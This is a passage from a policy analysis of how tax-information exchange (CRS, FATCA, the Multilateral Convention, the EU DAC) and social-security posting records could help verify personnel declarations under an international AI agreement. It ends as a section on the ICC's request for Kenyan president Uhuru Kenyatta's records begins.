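After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland suspended all exchange of tax information with Russia, including bulk data on bank accounts and answers to individual requests. The Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *Switzerland suspends exchange of tax-related information with Russia* (2022) gives the legal basis as the Multilateral Convention's public policy exception, which lets a state refuse to send information if sending it would go against the state's basic principles. It adds that all EU member states, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had done the same.

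Egypt Independent's *Switzerland suspends exchange of tax information with Russia as Ukraine war continues* reports that a Swiss spokesperson called the suspension a protection for taxpayers and "not a sanction", because nobody could guarantee that Russia would use the data properly. Switzerland's highest court later refused to allow help with a Russian request about people of Ukrainian nationality, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law.

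These decisions were sensible for a tax system, which can function without one partner's data for a few years. Under an AI agreement, two states would probably most want to check each other's declarations during a serious quarrel. But if they exchanged wage data under the Multilateral Convention, either could cite the same exception and stop sending them.

### The challenge to FATCA in Belgium

"Accidental Americans" are also challenging FATCA, which was probably never meant to cover them. They are citizens because they were born in the United States, though many left as small children. One of them, identified in court papers as JC, lives in Belgium. In 2020 JC's bank asked for an American tax form, and JC and an association of accidental Americans complained to the Belgian Data Protection Authority.

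In May 2023 the Belgian Data Protection Authority ruled that the transfers of bank data to the IRS were unlawful and banned them. The Brussels Court of Appeal annulled the ban that December because the authority had not given adequate reasons. In April 2025 the authority issued a new decision, which gave Belgium's finance ministry a year to bring the transfers into line with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Belgian state appealed again. The authority's *FATCA* (2025) sets out the history up to November 2025, when the Court of Appeal sent 13 questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

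*Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists the Brussels court's questions. The court asks whether a state may send data on all American nationals without first selecting accounts that pose a risk of tax avoidance. It notes that the agreement sets no limit on how long the IRS may keep the data, and that banks can choose whether to leave out accounts below the $50,000 threshold. It also asks whether it matters that the United States does not guarantee effective reciprocity.

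France's highest administrative court upheld a similar agreement in 2019, which gives Belgium some support. But the Brussels court thought the French judges had dealt with proportionality only briefly, and their ruling came before a 2022 judgment in which the EU court said that authorities may not collect personal data in a "general and undifferentiated manner", even for tax. The EU court is expected to answer in 2027 or 2028, according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026). The Belgian authority's one-year deadline expired in April 2026.

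The dispute has also spread to draft EU legislation. In October 2026 the leader of an association of accidental Americans asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, to confirm that its limits on large-scale transfers will still apply to automatic tax exchange. The draft's wording could suggest otherwise, according to Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*.

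Parties to an AI agreement could not rely on Belgium's strongest defence of its FATCA agreement, Article 96 of the GDPR. That article preserves international agreements made before 24 May 2016 if they complied with the EU law of the time. Belgium signed its agreement in 2014, but a new AI agreement would have to satisfy the GDPR in full.

A verifier who asked for a country's entire wage file would face the same objection as the IRS, that most people in the file have done nothing to attract attention. A request limited to the payrolls of declared laboratories, or to a list of known AI researchers, would be easier to defend. Time limits would be harder to settle, because a verifier might want to keep old files for many years to detect whether a state had changed its records, while European judges may want a deletion date.

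### What a wage exchange could copy

The common file format is probably the easiest part of the CRS to copy. Tax authorities send the same fields in the same structure and encrypt the file, and the receiving authority returns a message showing whether it arrived in a usable form. A wage file could work the same way, listing a person, an employer, a period and an amount of pay. But authorities can only exchange data that someone has collected. American employers do not put job titles on Form W-2, and Congress would have to change that before the IRS could send them abroad. The CRS needed similar changes, since banks had to start asking customers about tax residence.

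The yearly cycle would also be easy to copy, but it would be too slow for AI. Someone could join a secret project in January, finish training a model and leave before any foreign authority received a record. Many countries already collect payroll data every month or quarter, so they have no technical reason to wait for an annual file.

Peer review would be worth copying because it tests whether exchange works in practice. OECD (2025) reported that 97 per cent of the 118 jurisdictions assessed had laws that fully or substantially met the standard. When reviewers examined how the system operated in 108 jurisdictions, they rated only 68 "on track" and found fundamental deficiencies in 21. These results suggest that passing a law is much easier than making banks obey it. The tax office that receives a bank's data cannot see the accounts the bank left out, so reviewers also examine how each government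 supervises its own banks.

The incentives that sustain the exchange of bank data would not carry over to an AI agreement. Governments have identified at least €135 billion in extra revenue through exchange of tax information and related measures, such as voluntary disclosure programmes, but a list of another country's AI researchers would bring in hardly any tax. FATCA's penalty worked because banks everywhere wanted American investments. The threat of losing access to advanced chips might give an AI agreement some similar leverage, but a secret state project that already had its chips could ignore it.

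Employment reporting would also differ because a bank has little stake in hiding a customer's account, whereas a laboratory reporting its own staff may itself have something to conceal. Peer review could test whether a tax office supervises employers properly, but it would do little good if the government had asked the laboratory to leave people out of its reports.

A CRS report goes to the country where the account holder lives. Britain, for example, sends France data on French residents' accounts in London so that France can tax them. Existing schemes for exchanging wage data for tax purposes work in much the same way. Most of the people on an American or Chinese personnel declaration would live and work in the country that submitted it. The verifier would therefore need that country's records on its own residents, which the CRS gives no foreign government a right to see.

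## Exchange on request and the limits on non-tax use

Tax authorities can also ask each other about particular people. Exchange on request has no fixed list of data, so one authority can ask another who employs a researcher and what the job pays, which the bank reports leave out. The procedure is routine, with many thousands of requests a year according to the OECD. The Global Forum, which also oversees it, has 172 members.

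### Three kinds of agreement

A tax information exchange agreement (TIEA) is a treaty that commits two governments to answer each other's requests for tax information, and does little else. States usually sign one with a low-tax territory, where there is too little double taxation to justify a full tax treaty. Many follow the OECD's 2002 model, under which the requesting authority identifies the person it is investigating, states the tax purpose of the request, and confirms that it has already tried the means available in its own country to get the information.

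Full tax treaties mainly settle which of two countries may tax what. Most also have an article on exchanging information, usually based on Article 26 of the OECD's model treaty. Article 26 allows countries to share information on request, automatically or on their own initiative.

The Multilateral Convention does the same for a large group of countries. It opened in 1988 to members of the OECD and the Council of Europe, and a 2010 protocol amended it and opened it to all other countries. By May 2023 it had 147 participating jurisdictions. The amended text (OECD and Council of Europe, *The Multilateral Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters*, 2011) covers compulsory social security contributions as well as taxes, unless a state has opted out of that part. A request could therefore concern unpaid contributions, and the authorities that collect them could receive the reply.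 A state that receives a request must also use its powers to gather information it does not yet hold, even if it has no use of its own for that information.

### Foreseeable relevance

These agreements generally apply the same test of foreseeable relevance, which means the information must plausibly matter to the requesting state's taxes. According to the explanatory report published with the Convention, the test should allow exchange "to the widest possible extent" but exclude "fishing expeditions", which are searches made in the hope of finding something suspicious.

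The European Union's highest court considered how closely a state must check a request in *Berlioz Investment Fund*, decided in May 2017. French tax officials wanted to know whether a French company should have withheld tax from dividends it paid to Berlioz, its parent company in Luxembourg. At their request, Luxembourg's tax office ordered Berlioz to answer a list of questions. Berlioz answered most but refused to name its own shareholders or give the size of their holdings, because it thought these details were irrelevant to the French tax. Luxembourg fined it €250,000, which a court later cut to €150,000.

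The EU court ruled that Berlioz could challenge the order, because an order for information that has no foreseeable relevance is unlawful. But the tax office and the judges in Luxembourg only had to check that the information was not manifestly irrelevant to the French inquiry. The judges could read the whole request, while Berlioz had a right to know only which taxpayer it concerned and its tax purpose.

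A laboratory could use the same argument against an order to hand over its payroll. It would probably lose if the request gave a believable tax purpose, but should win if the stated purpose was to check an AI declaration.

A request can cover a group of people without naming them. The OECD has accepted such requests since 2012, if the requesting state describes the group in detail and explains why it believes the members have broken its tax law. The EU court set similar conditions in 2021. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court let the Swiss tax authority answer a French request about more than 40,000 accounts at the bank UBS, which France had identified by number. The judges voted three to two, and the majority relied on French assurances that prosecutors would not use the data in their criminal case against the bank.

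The staff of one laboratory are a much smaller group than that, and easy to describe. But a foreign government that wanted the whole payroll would still need grounds to suspect the staff of evading its taxes, and few of them would owe it any tax.

### What binds the United States and China

The main tax instrument between the United States and China, an income tax agreement signed in 1984, provides for the exchange of information "necessary" for applying the agreement or the two countries' income tax laws. The OECD considers this older wording to have much the same effect as foreseeable relevance. The agreement limits the information to tax purposes and lacks a clause allowing other uses. The OECD added such a clause to the text of Article 26 only in 2012. In February 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would review whether to suspend or terminate the agreement.

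The Multilateral Convention does not give the United States and China a second channel, because they have joined different versions. The original has been in force for the United States since January 1995, according to the White House's *Message to the Senate from the President Regarding a Tax Convention* (2012). The United States signed the 2010 protocol amending it on 27 May 2010, but the Senate has to approve the protocol before the president can ratify it. *Senate Treaty Document 112-5* (2012) shows that the protocol went to the Foreign Relations Committee in May 2012. The Congressional Record (2016) shows that the committee recommended approval almost four years later, but the full Senate has apparently never voted on it. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Council of Europe, so it could join only the amended version, which took effect there in 2016.

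The Senate did approve four other delayed protocols in 2019, which amended tax treaties with Luxembourg, Switzerland, Japan and Spain. *Senate Ratifies Several Stalled Tax Treaty Protocols*, a note from the accounting firm BDO, attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul's concerns about taxpayers' privacy. If privacy concerns could delay ordinary tax cooperation with Switzerland for years, an agreement to send American engineers' pay records to Beijing would presumably face stronger opposition.

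| Agreement | In force between the US and mainland China? | Use of the data for purposes other than tax |
|---|---|---|
| **Income tax agreement of 1984** | Yes | No provision |
| **Multilateral Convention** | No, because they have joined different versions | If the sender's law allows it and the sender consents |
| **TIEA** | None, though the US has one with Hong Kong | Under the OECD model, with the sender's written consent |

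### Forty researchers

Suppose two states, A and B, have joined the amended Convention and signed an AI agreement that requires personnel declarations. A's officials have found 40 researchers who used to publish with B's leading laboratories but are missing from B's declaration. The officials want to know who paid these researchers last year, and how much.

The AI office must go through A's competent authority rather than write to B's tax office directly. The Convention requires the request to indicate, where appropriate, which agency started it. The request would also give the researchers' names and addresses. It has to concern particular persons or transactions, and it meets this requirement because A has named all 40 researchers.

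The request fails the foreseeable relevance test. If a researcher has always lived and worked in B, no tax in A depends on who pays their salary. B would decline, and the Convention requires it to give its reason as soon as possible.

A few of the 40 may have a tax connection with A. Two might have kept homes there and still count as residents, and three might have worked there until recently and left with stock options. If A's tax office had real questions about these five, it could ask B for their employers and salaries. B would probably have to answer, but A would learn nothing about the other 35.

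A could also invent a tax reason. B's officials would not examine a plausible request closely, and in the EU they would only have to check that the information requested was not manifestly irrelevant. They would probably notice if all 40 people had worked on language models, though perhaps not if A asked about five at a time. But A would be breaking the Convention, and it could not openly use the answers to accuse B of an incomplete declaration.

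B can also refuse even a proper tax request if A has not made reasonable use of its own powers, or if A's tax office could not obtain the same kind of information at home. It may also rely on the public policy exception that Switzerland used against Russia. According to the explanatory report, this exception should matter only in extreme cases, but one of the report's examples is a state secret, such as sensitive information held by secret services, and a military AI laboratory's payroll might well qualify as one.

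Some states may also tell people about a request before answering it. This reasonably protects taxpayers, but it would warn a hidden team that a foreign government had some of its members' names.

### Using tax data for something else

Suppose B has answered the genuine request about the five researchers, and A's tax office now has their pay records. By default, A's AI office cannot see them, because the Convention allows only the people and bodies concerned with taxes, including the courts, to see and use what B sent.

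There are two small exceptions. If A's tax office relies on the records in open court, anyone may quote what became public there. If the records lead the tax office to raise a researcher's assessed income from 80,000 to 600,000, it may tell other departments the new total if A's law permits it and doing so does not reveal B's information. The AI office might then learn that the researcher was very well paid, but not who was paying.

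Anything more counts as non-tax use, which the OECD calls "wider use". Tax agreements that permit it usually set two conditions, according to the OECD's *Facilitating the Use of Tax-Treaty-Exchanged Information for Non-Tax Purposes* (2023). The laws of both states must allow tax authorities to share information for the same specific purpose, and the state that supplied the information must authorise the use beforehand. The Multilateral Convention is slightly less strict, since it refers only to the supplying state's law. In practice, A's tax officials would also need permission under their own secrecy law.

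In this example, B's law would have to let B's tax office share wage records for checking AI declarations. None of the national secrecy laws discussed earlier expressly allows this. A and B could meet the legal condition by each passing a suitable law when they joined the AI agreement.

The authorisation is harder to get. A wants to use the records to show that B's declaration is incomplete, so A would be asking B for permission to collect evidence against B. B could refuse or simply not reply, since the Convention sets no deadline for authorising another use. This differs from a money-laundering case, where the two governments usually want to catch the same criminal.

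If B agreed, the AI office would have to keep the records confidential and use them only for the purpose B had authorised. It could not pass them to an international verifier on its own initiative. The Convention allows a recipient to pass information to another party to the treaty with the original sender's permission, but an international inspection body is not a party.

A more basic limit is that non-tax use covers only data a state has already obtained for tax purposes. A's tax office never received the records of the 35 researchers who have no connection with A, so it would have no records of them to share even if B authorised non-tax use.

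The explanatory report mentions the alternative of obtaining the information again under a treaty made for the other purpose, such as a European convention on mutual assistance in criminal matters. An AI agreement with its own clause on wage records would work the same way, and A would not need a tax reason for any of the 40 names.

#### How often states allow it

The Global Forum surveyed its members in 2023. Of 146 jurisdictions that answered, 34 (23 per cent) had used exchanged information for a non-tax purpose. Of 145 that answered a separate question, 44 (30 per cent) had authorised another state to do so. These figures don't measure how often each jurisdiction did either. About 70 per cent of the requests were between European countries.

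The most common non-tax purpose was fighting money laundering and terrorist financing, followed by criminal prosecutions and investigations of fraud and corruption. Many countries already have laws that let tax officials help with such cases, so both countries' laws are likely to allow it.

At least 18 of 140 respondents reported difficulties. Some authorities had refused because their own law did not allow tax data to be used for the proposed purpose. Others gave no clear reason or never replied. Some claimed that the treaty forbade the use, although the treaty allowed it under certain conditions. Permission could also arrive too late to help an investigation, and respondents found the paperwork slow. The OECD suggests that many states never ask, either because they do not know that they can or because they are unsure whether the other country's law permits the use.

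Under the EU's directive on tax cooperation, a member state can send the others a list of the non-tax purposes its law allows. They may then use the information it provides for any listed purpose without asking each time. An equivalent list in an AI agreement could stop a state from blocking an individual inquiry by delaying its reply, although the state might still be able to withdraw the list.

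Fifteen Latin American governments have signed the 2018 Punta del Este Declaration, which called for using exchanged tax information against corruption and other crimes. In 2022 the region's members of the Global Forum approved a framework for doing so, and that November three countries began a pilot.

The OECD based its own proposal on this work. Competent authorities would sign an agreement listing the permitted purposes and the agencies that could receive data. They could promise to approve every request that met the agreed conditions, or give permission in advance and require a report afterwards. These reports would be a problem for an AI agreement, because A would have to tell B which researchers it was looking into.

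Since the survey, the EU has gone further than the G20, a group of large economies. In September 2023 the G20's leaders took note of the OECD's proposal, which is weaker than endorsing it. The following month the EU amended its directive. Since January 2026 a member state's tax authority may pass exchanged information to the officials who enforce EU sanctions without asking the state that supplied it. The member states gave up their individual vetoes over a use that has more to do with security than with tax. However, they had already agreed on the sanctions and were not using the data to check one another.

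### Tax officials on foreign soil

Under tax treaties, one state's tax officials can also attend part of an investigation that another state's tax office is carrying out. This arrangement, called a tax examination abroad, is the part of tax cooperation that most resembles an inspection.

An AI company could prompt such an inquiry for ordinary tax reasons. Suppose a laboratory in B has a subsidiary in A and charges it 90 million a year for the work of 300 researchers. The charge reduces the subsidiary's taxable profit, so A's tax office may want to know whether the 300 people exist, what they are paid and what they work on. It could ask B to examine the laboratory's payroll and let A's officials attend. Because A's tax depends on the answer, the request would easily pass the relevance test.

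A would normally ask for the information first, and then for permission to attend once B had decided that a special examination was necessary. The explanatory report advises states not to ask to attend in minor cases. A should describe its domestic tax case and explain why its officials need to attend in person.

The host state, B, chooses the time and place, admits the visitors only to the part that concerns them, and decides whether they may suggest questions or only watch. It may also refuse the request. Some states regard the presence of foreign officials as an infringement of their sovereignty, and under the Convention they may announce in advance that they will generally refuse. Other states admit the visitors only if the taxpayer does not object.

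The OECD's model TIEA goes a little further by letting visiting officials, with the host's permission, interview people and examine records if those concerned consent in writing. EU law goes further still. A member state must accept a visit or give reasons for refusing within 60 days, and the visitors may question people and examine records under the host's procedures. Since 2024, two or more EU states have also been able to run a joint audit and write a single report on it.

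The visiting officials must keep what they learn secret. If B had declared 120 people and A's officials saw 300 researchers on the laboratory's payroll, they could use that figure to assess the subsidiary's tax but could not share it with A's AI office without B's permission. Repeated visits might make B suspect that the tax case was a pretext, and B could then refuse the next visit.

### The UN's draft tax convention

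UN members are negotiating a framework convention on tax cooperation that could eventually change these rules, and the UN expects final texts by 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, so even a convention that relaxed the rules would not soon help the two leading AI states check each other's declarations.

The UN drafts are restrictive in ways that matter to a verifier. The January draft, *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), provided for exchanging information about taxes of every kind but excluded social security contributions, which the Multilateral Convention covers. It allowed only people concerned with taxes to use the information and had no clause permitting other uses with the sender's consent. The July draft kept this wording, according to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026).

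The negotiators have not settled on a relevance test. The July text has two versions in brackets, covering information that "is foreseeably relevant" or information that "may be relevant". The second would make it easier to get an answer about a researcher who might owe tax to the requesting state, but would not help with the 35 who plainly owe it nothing.

At the August session in New York, Austria proposed deleting the whole article on exchange. It argued that a framework convention should not create a separate standard, and Poland, Britain, Czechia, Italy, France and Norway agreed. India wanted to keep the article but make it more general. Brazil pointed out that the existing system leaves out about 60 UN members that do not belong to the Global Forum. It also warned that many states would refuse to sign a convention that forced them to follow a different standard.

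The article on administrative assistance mentions examinations abroad but leaves the procedures to later protocols or other agreements. China wanted states to be able to opt out of parts of this article, and warned that many would otherwise be unable or unwilling to sign. The draft's final provisions allow no reservations. China's position suggests it would want similar opt-outs in an AI agreement that let foreign officials examine its payrolls.

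Tax Justice Network (2026) opposes the exchange article for a different reason, objecting that the wording would import rules from the OECD, where many countries had no say. It would prefer one paragraph telling the convention's members to negotiate a new system. It has also proposed a UN centre that would collect tax data directly from governments, free of the usual confidentiality rules for exchanged tax information. An international AI verifier would need a similar right to receive data, but the proposed centre would work mainly with company reports and national totals, not individual pay records.

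The negotiators published a revised draft on 16 November 2026 for a session in Nairobi that runs until 10 December. *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, an account of the talks by the Center for Economic and Social Rights, a campaign group, found that the draft met some of the states' demands but left several of the most important questions open.

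## Exchanges that already carry employment data

A few existing schemes routinely send employment data across borders, without anyone first having to suspect a particular person. Tax offices in the EU exchange data on wages, and the EU's social insurance institutions tell each other about workers whose employers send them abroad temporarily. Many other countries have bilateral social security agreements. Large multinationals also report how many people they employ in each country.

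### Wages in the EU tax directive

The EU's Directive on Administrative Cooperation (DAC) has required the 27 member states to exchange data on employment income since 2015. If a German resident earns wages in France, the French tax authority sends Germany what it holds about those wages. Accountancy Europe's *Additional points DAC consultation* (2024) notes that the country where the income arises would normally have the right to tax it. The data is still useful to Germany because it generally expects its residents to declare their worldwide income.

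Employers file nothing extra for this, since each tax authority takes the data from national databases. The European Court of Auditors' *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021) says those databases hold names, addresses, birth dates, tax numbers, income and tax withheld, but does not mention the employer, the job or the dates of employment. A German official might therefore learn that a Berlin resident earned €180,000 in France, but not that an AI company paid it.

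Reusing existing files keeps the exchange cheap. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which evaluates the directive between 2018 and 2023, puts the yearly cost to tax authorities at about €42 million, or roughly €1.6 million per member state. That covers all the data they exchange, including bank accounts and companies' tax rulings. Businesses pay another €604 million, but €550 million of that is for the rules on bank accounts.

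Using the data has been harder than sending it. Between 2015 and 2017, only 2 per cent of the taxpayers in these exchanges had a tax number from the country receiving the record, so tax offices had to match the rest by name, address and birth date. The European Court of Auditors visited five member states and found overall match rates between 68 and 99 per cent. Of the 75 records of income and property it traced, tax offices had matched 51 to a taxpayer, but the auditors found evidence that officials had used only 13 in a tax review or audit.

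The data have improved since then. The European Commission reports that tax authorities cannot match 5 to 15 per cent of the data in the directive's first four kinds of exchange. Akcigit and colleagues, who had only names and institutions, failed to match 37 per cent. A tax office can write off a few unmatched records as lost revenue, but a verifier with 1,000 records would have to explain 50 to 150 unmatched ones, any of which might belong to a member of an undeclared team.

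#### The 2026 revision

Member states can still leave out some categories of income, and some do not separate employment income from directors' fees. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026), published in June, would merge the directive and its eight amendments into one text. States would have to exchange six categories, including employment income, wherever the information is available.

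The proposal would also widen the meaning of "available". At present a tax authority sends what is in its own files, but under the new definition it would also have to send relevant information from registers kept by other national authorities. This might bring in some social insurance files, which usually name the employer, but the duty would still cover only information about the listed kinds of income.

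A new tool would check whether a tax number belongs to the person reported under it and return only a hit or no hit. Tax authorities would have to use it, but it would be optional for banks and other reporting businesses. The European Commission expects setup to cost member states €15 million to €25 million in total. A verifier could use a similar tool to detect invented people on a personnel declaration, but would need a second query to check whether a person works for a given employer.

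All member states must agree to the proposal, as EY's *European Commission publishes proposals on Tax Omnibus and DAC recast* (2026) notes. Ireland, which chairs the Council of the EU until the end of December, wanted a political agreement by then. Matheson's *The DAC Recast* (2026) calls that goal ambitious. The changes would take effect in stages between 2028 and 2030, according to danovky.cz's *European Commission proposes recast of DAC directives*.

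### The A1 certificate

People in the EU normally pay social insurance contributions in the country where they work. An employer who sends someone to another member state for up to two years can keep that person in the home country's system instead. To prove this, the employer applies to the home country's social insurance institution for a form called Portable Document A1.

The A1 identifies the worker and employer, and gives the host country, place of work and dates of the posting. It has no field for pay or occupation. Self-employed people can also get one, so it covers some contractors missing from payroll files. Agence Europe's *Social security* reports that authorities in 32 countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, issued 5.6 million A1 certificates in 2024.

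Institutions also send the details to the host country through the Electronic Exchange of Social Security Information (EESSI), a network that replaced paper forms with standard electronic messages. *Report on overview and analysis of Member States’ tools, processes and procedures* (Geraci, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 institutions in 28 European countries and found that all the countries concerned had used a compulsory notification for postings since July 2021. Some institutions decide on an application almost at once and others take several weeks, which is still much faster than an annual tax exchange.

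The conditions for a posting could also interest a verifier. The employer must do substantial business in the home country, which is meant to exclude shell companies. The worker must already belong to the home country's insurance system and may not replace another posted worker. Geraci and colleagues found that 97 per cent of institutions check the worker's earlier insurance. Only 53 per cent check the employer's turnover, which might be the better way to spot a shell company.

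Most of these checks rely on what the applicant declares. Seventeen institutions compare applications with other records to detect fraud, but only three use risk models. Only Spain and Poland could supply fraud statistics, so nobody knows how many of the 5.6 million certificates are wrong.

A host country that doubts a certificate cannot simply ignore it. In the *Altun* case, Belgian inspectors found that Bulgarian companies posting building workers to Belgium did almost no business in Bulgaria. Belgium asked the Bulgarian institution to withdraw the certificates, but the reply did not address the inspectors' findings. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that a court in the host country may disregard a certificate obtained by fraud if the issuing institution does not reconsider it within a reasonable time. A state that had certified its own staff list would probably give an AI verifier the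 same kind of reply, and the verifier would have no court to appeal to.

### From Paris to Munich

Suppose an AI laboratory in Paris sends a researcher to work with a partner company in Munich from 1 March 2026 to 31 August 2027. The laboratory keeps paying the salary, and the researcher moves to Munich and becomes a German tax resident.

The laboratory applies for an A1 in France. Once the French institution issues it, EESSI transmits the details to Germany, perhaps within days. The researcher keeps paying French contributions, so no German employer files the usual notification with its nine-digit activity key. Without the A1, a verifier reading the German social insurance file would find no record of the researcher, despite their working in Munich every day.

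The tax data arrive much later. France should send its information on the researcher's 2026 pay by the end of June 2027, but the deadline runs from the end of the year in which the information became available, which can be later than the year the researcher earned the pay. The European Court of Auditors found that states mostly met the legal deadline but sent the data an average of twelve months after the end of the tax year concerned. At that pace, the German tax office would receive the record in December 2027, more than three months after the researcher returned to Paris.

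| Authority | What it would know | When |
|---|---|---|
| **French social insurance bodies and tax authority** | Employer, job title, contract dates and monthly pay | The month after each payment |
| **French institution issuing the A1** | Employer, place of work in Munich and planned dates | When the laboratory applies |
| **German social insurance authorities** | Researcher's identity, French employer, place of work and dates, but not pay | Probably spring 2026 |
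| **German tax office** | Researcher's identity, French pay and any French tax withheld, but perhaps not the employer | Between June and December 2027 |

Germany would then hold nearly everything a verifier wants except the job title, but the data would be in two files under separate secrecy laws. Geraci and colleagues recommend closer data sharing between social security, labour and tax authorities, which suggests that few countries routinely combine such files.

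Small changes in the facts would alter the result. If the researcher went to Munich for only four months and kept a home in Paris, Germany would normally have no right to tax the salary and would receive no tax data about it, but the researcher would still need the A1. If the researcher moved to Germany but the payroll file still showed the old Paris address, French officials might not realise they had anything to send.

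### Social security agreements outside the EU

Elsewhere, countries mostly deal with postings through bilateral social security agreements, which Americans call totalization agreements. These agreements spare employers from paying contributions in two countries for the same work. They also let people combine their years of work in each country to qualify for a pension.

Someone on a temporary posting stays in the home country's system, usually for up to five years under the American agreements. The employer proves this with a certificate of coverage, the counterpart of the A1. To apply for one, an American employer gives the Social Security Administration the worker's name, date and place of birth, citizenship, Social Security number and date of hire. The employer also gives its name and address in both countries and the dates of the transfer, but is not asked for the worker's salary.

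The certificate normally goes to the employer, who shows it if officials in the host country ask why nobody is paying contributions there. Some agreements provide for sending copies to the other country's agency, but nothing outside Europe matches the scale of EESSI. The agencies also exchange insurance histories when someone claims a pension based on work in both countries, but a 30-year-old researcher would not make that claim for about 35 years, which is too late for the exchange to be useful.

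The United States has about 30 of these agreements, including with Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea. It has none with China, India, Israel, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. China has its own agreements with about a dozen countries, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada. German and Japanese authorities can therefore receive certificates from both the United States and China, which cannot get them from each other.

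The United States and China have no social security agreement, so an engineer whom an American company sends to Shanghai will generally owe contributions in both countries. Both governments should therefore have a record of the job, whereas under an agreement only one would. But neither government tells the other what its record contains.

### Employee counts in country-by-country reports

Multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million ($850 million in the United States) must tell their tax authority how much they earn, how much tax they pay and how many full-time-equivalent employees they have in each country. Several thousand groups file these country-by-country reports, and more than a hundred jurisdictions have joined the OECD scheme for them. Companies may count contractors who take part in their ordinary business, and they may use the year-end figure or an average,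 so two laboratories of the same size can report different numbers of employees.

Another part of the report lists the group's companies in each country and their main activities, with research and development as one option. If a state had declared no frontier AI staff, but a language model company reported a research subsidiary and 300 employees there, the verifier would have good reason to ask the state what those employees do.

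The group files its report within twelve months of the end of its financial year, and the tax authority normally has three more months to send it to the other countries where the group operates. A report for 2025 may therefore reach them as late as March 2027. The United States has not joined the multilateral agreement for this exchange. It makes bilateral arrangements instead, and apparently has none in force with China.

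The OECD's rules on appropriate use let tax authorities use the reports to look for signs that a group is shifting profits and to produce economic statistics. Officials may use a report to decide whom to audit, but not as the only basis for calculating a company's tax. A state that breaks these rules risks losing access to other countries' reports. The rules do not permit using the reports to check the number of AI staff, so an agreement would need to allow it.

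Tax authorities do little to check the counts. In the five countries that the European Court of Auditors visited, they relied on companies' goodwill to file, and four tested reports only against technical criteria. Of 50 reports the auditors sampled from 2016 and 2017, officials had used two for tax follow-up and had not used 30 at all. The European Commission nevertheless estimates that the reports bring in €5.6 billion a year in extra tax. Perhaps officials came to use them more, or companies changed their behaviour because they expected officials to check.

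A separate EU law is making some of these figures public. Large multinationals operating in the EU must publish a similar report, and most of those whose financial year is the calendar year must publish their first by the end of December 2026. The report gives employee numbers for each EU country but combines most other countries into a single total, so an AI company's American and Chinese staff would be counted together.

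### Teams that never cross a border

Suppose a French company with no foreign operations employs 200 people on a secret AI project, and all of them live and work in France. The tax directive does not require France to send data about them, because they are French residents. The company has no reason to apply for an A1 or a certificate of coverage, and it does not file a country-by-country report because it operates only in France. France could hold a correct wage record for each of the 200 without any other government learning about them.

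If ten of them lived abroad, France would report those ten but send each record only to the country where that person lived. Five countries might receive two names each. None of them could tell that the people worked on the same project, particularly if the records did not include the employer.

Like the exchange of bank data, these schemes exist to help governments deal with people and companies that have ties to two countries. A state that wanted to hide a team could keep it out of all four schemes by recruiting at home. Country-by-country reports are a partial exception, since a French multinational's report includes its staff in France and goes to other countries where it operates. But 200 extra people would hardly be noticeable in a workforce of 20,000.

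The DAC is the best model for a wage-data exchange, even though the A1 has more useful fields. An A1 exists only because an employer applied for it, so an employer can hide a worker by not applying, just as it could by leaving the worker out of a personnel declaration. The DAC uses records that the state already keeps for its own taxes. An employer could still leave someone off the payroll, but tax deductions and workers' own claims discourage that. The DAC also covers individual pay, which the A1 and the country-by-country reports do not.

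An AI agreement would have to change the rule about residence, so that each state sent records on people working inside its own borders. The records should include the employer's name, the place of work and the dates, as the A1 does, and states should send a notice when someone starts or leaves instead of waiting for the end of the year.

The EU's enforcement would be much harder to copy. By July 2020 the Commission had opened 62 legal procedures against member states that were late in writing the DAC and its amendments into national law, and it can take a state that does not comply to court. The United States and China are not subject to any such court, and it is hard to imagine either accepting one for its payroll files.

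## When international bodies asked states for personal records

Tax offices help one another partly because each expects to need help later. An international verifier would hold no tax files of its own, so it would have nothing to offer in return. Other international bodies have faced this problem when seeking individuals' records from a reluctant government. The best documented case concerns the tax, bank and telephone records of Uhuru Kenyatta, who became president of Kenya during the dispute.

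### The request for Kenyatta's records

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its prosecutors accused Kenyatta of orchestrating attacks after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007. At least 1,100 people died in the violence and 650,000 had to leave their homes, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Kenyan President's Trial Adjourned Until October*. Kenyatta denied the charges.

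The prosecutors believed that Kenyatta had paid for the attacks, so in April 2012 they asked the Kenyan government for his financial and other records. Kenya had joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, so it had to cooperate with the court's investigations. Kenyan officials replied that they had passed the request to the responsible departments and that the work would take some time. In March 2013 Kenyatta won the presidency, which put him in charge of the government that had been asked for his records.

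In November 2013 the prosecutors asked the judges to find that Kenya had failed to comply. International Justice Monitor's *Kenya's Attorney General says a court order is needed* describes a hearing the following February at which the attorney general, Githu Muigai, explained the delay. He said that Kenyan law protected individual privacy, so the government could release the records only with Kenyatta's consent and with orders from both the ICC judges and Kenya's High Court. When a judge asked, Muigai said he had never sought Kenyatta's consent. The prosecution pointed out that it had made the request 22 months earlier and was hearing this objection for the first time.

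A tax office could make much the same argument to a verifier. The judges rejected Kenya's argument on 31 March 2014, holding that a deficiency in national law "cannot be raised as a shield" against the duty to cooperate. The Rome Statute also requires each member to have procedures in its own law for the kinds of help the court may request, so Kenya should already have had a legal gateway. The judges postponed the trial until October and told the prosecutors to send a more detailed request, but did not yet make a finding against Kenya.

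The revised request, dated 8 April 2014, covered eight categories of records, most of them for the period from June 2007 to December 2010. Kenyatta's lawyer called it a "fishing expedition", as IWPR's *Prosecutors Say Nairobi Still Withholding Evidence* reported. In July the judges ruled that the request was specific, relevant and necessary. That left Kenya with no legal argument against the request itself, and the dispute shifted to what its officials could find.

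### What Kenya delivered

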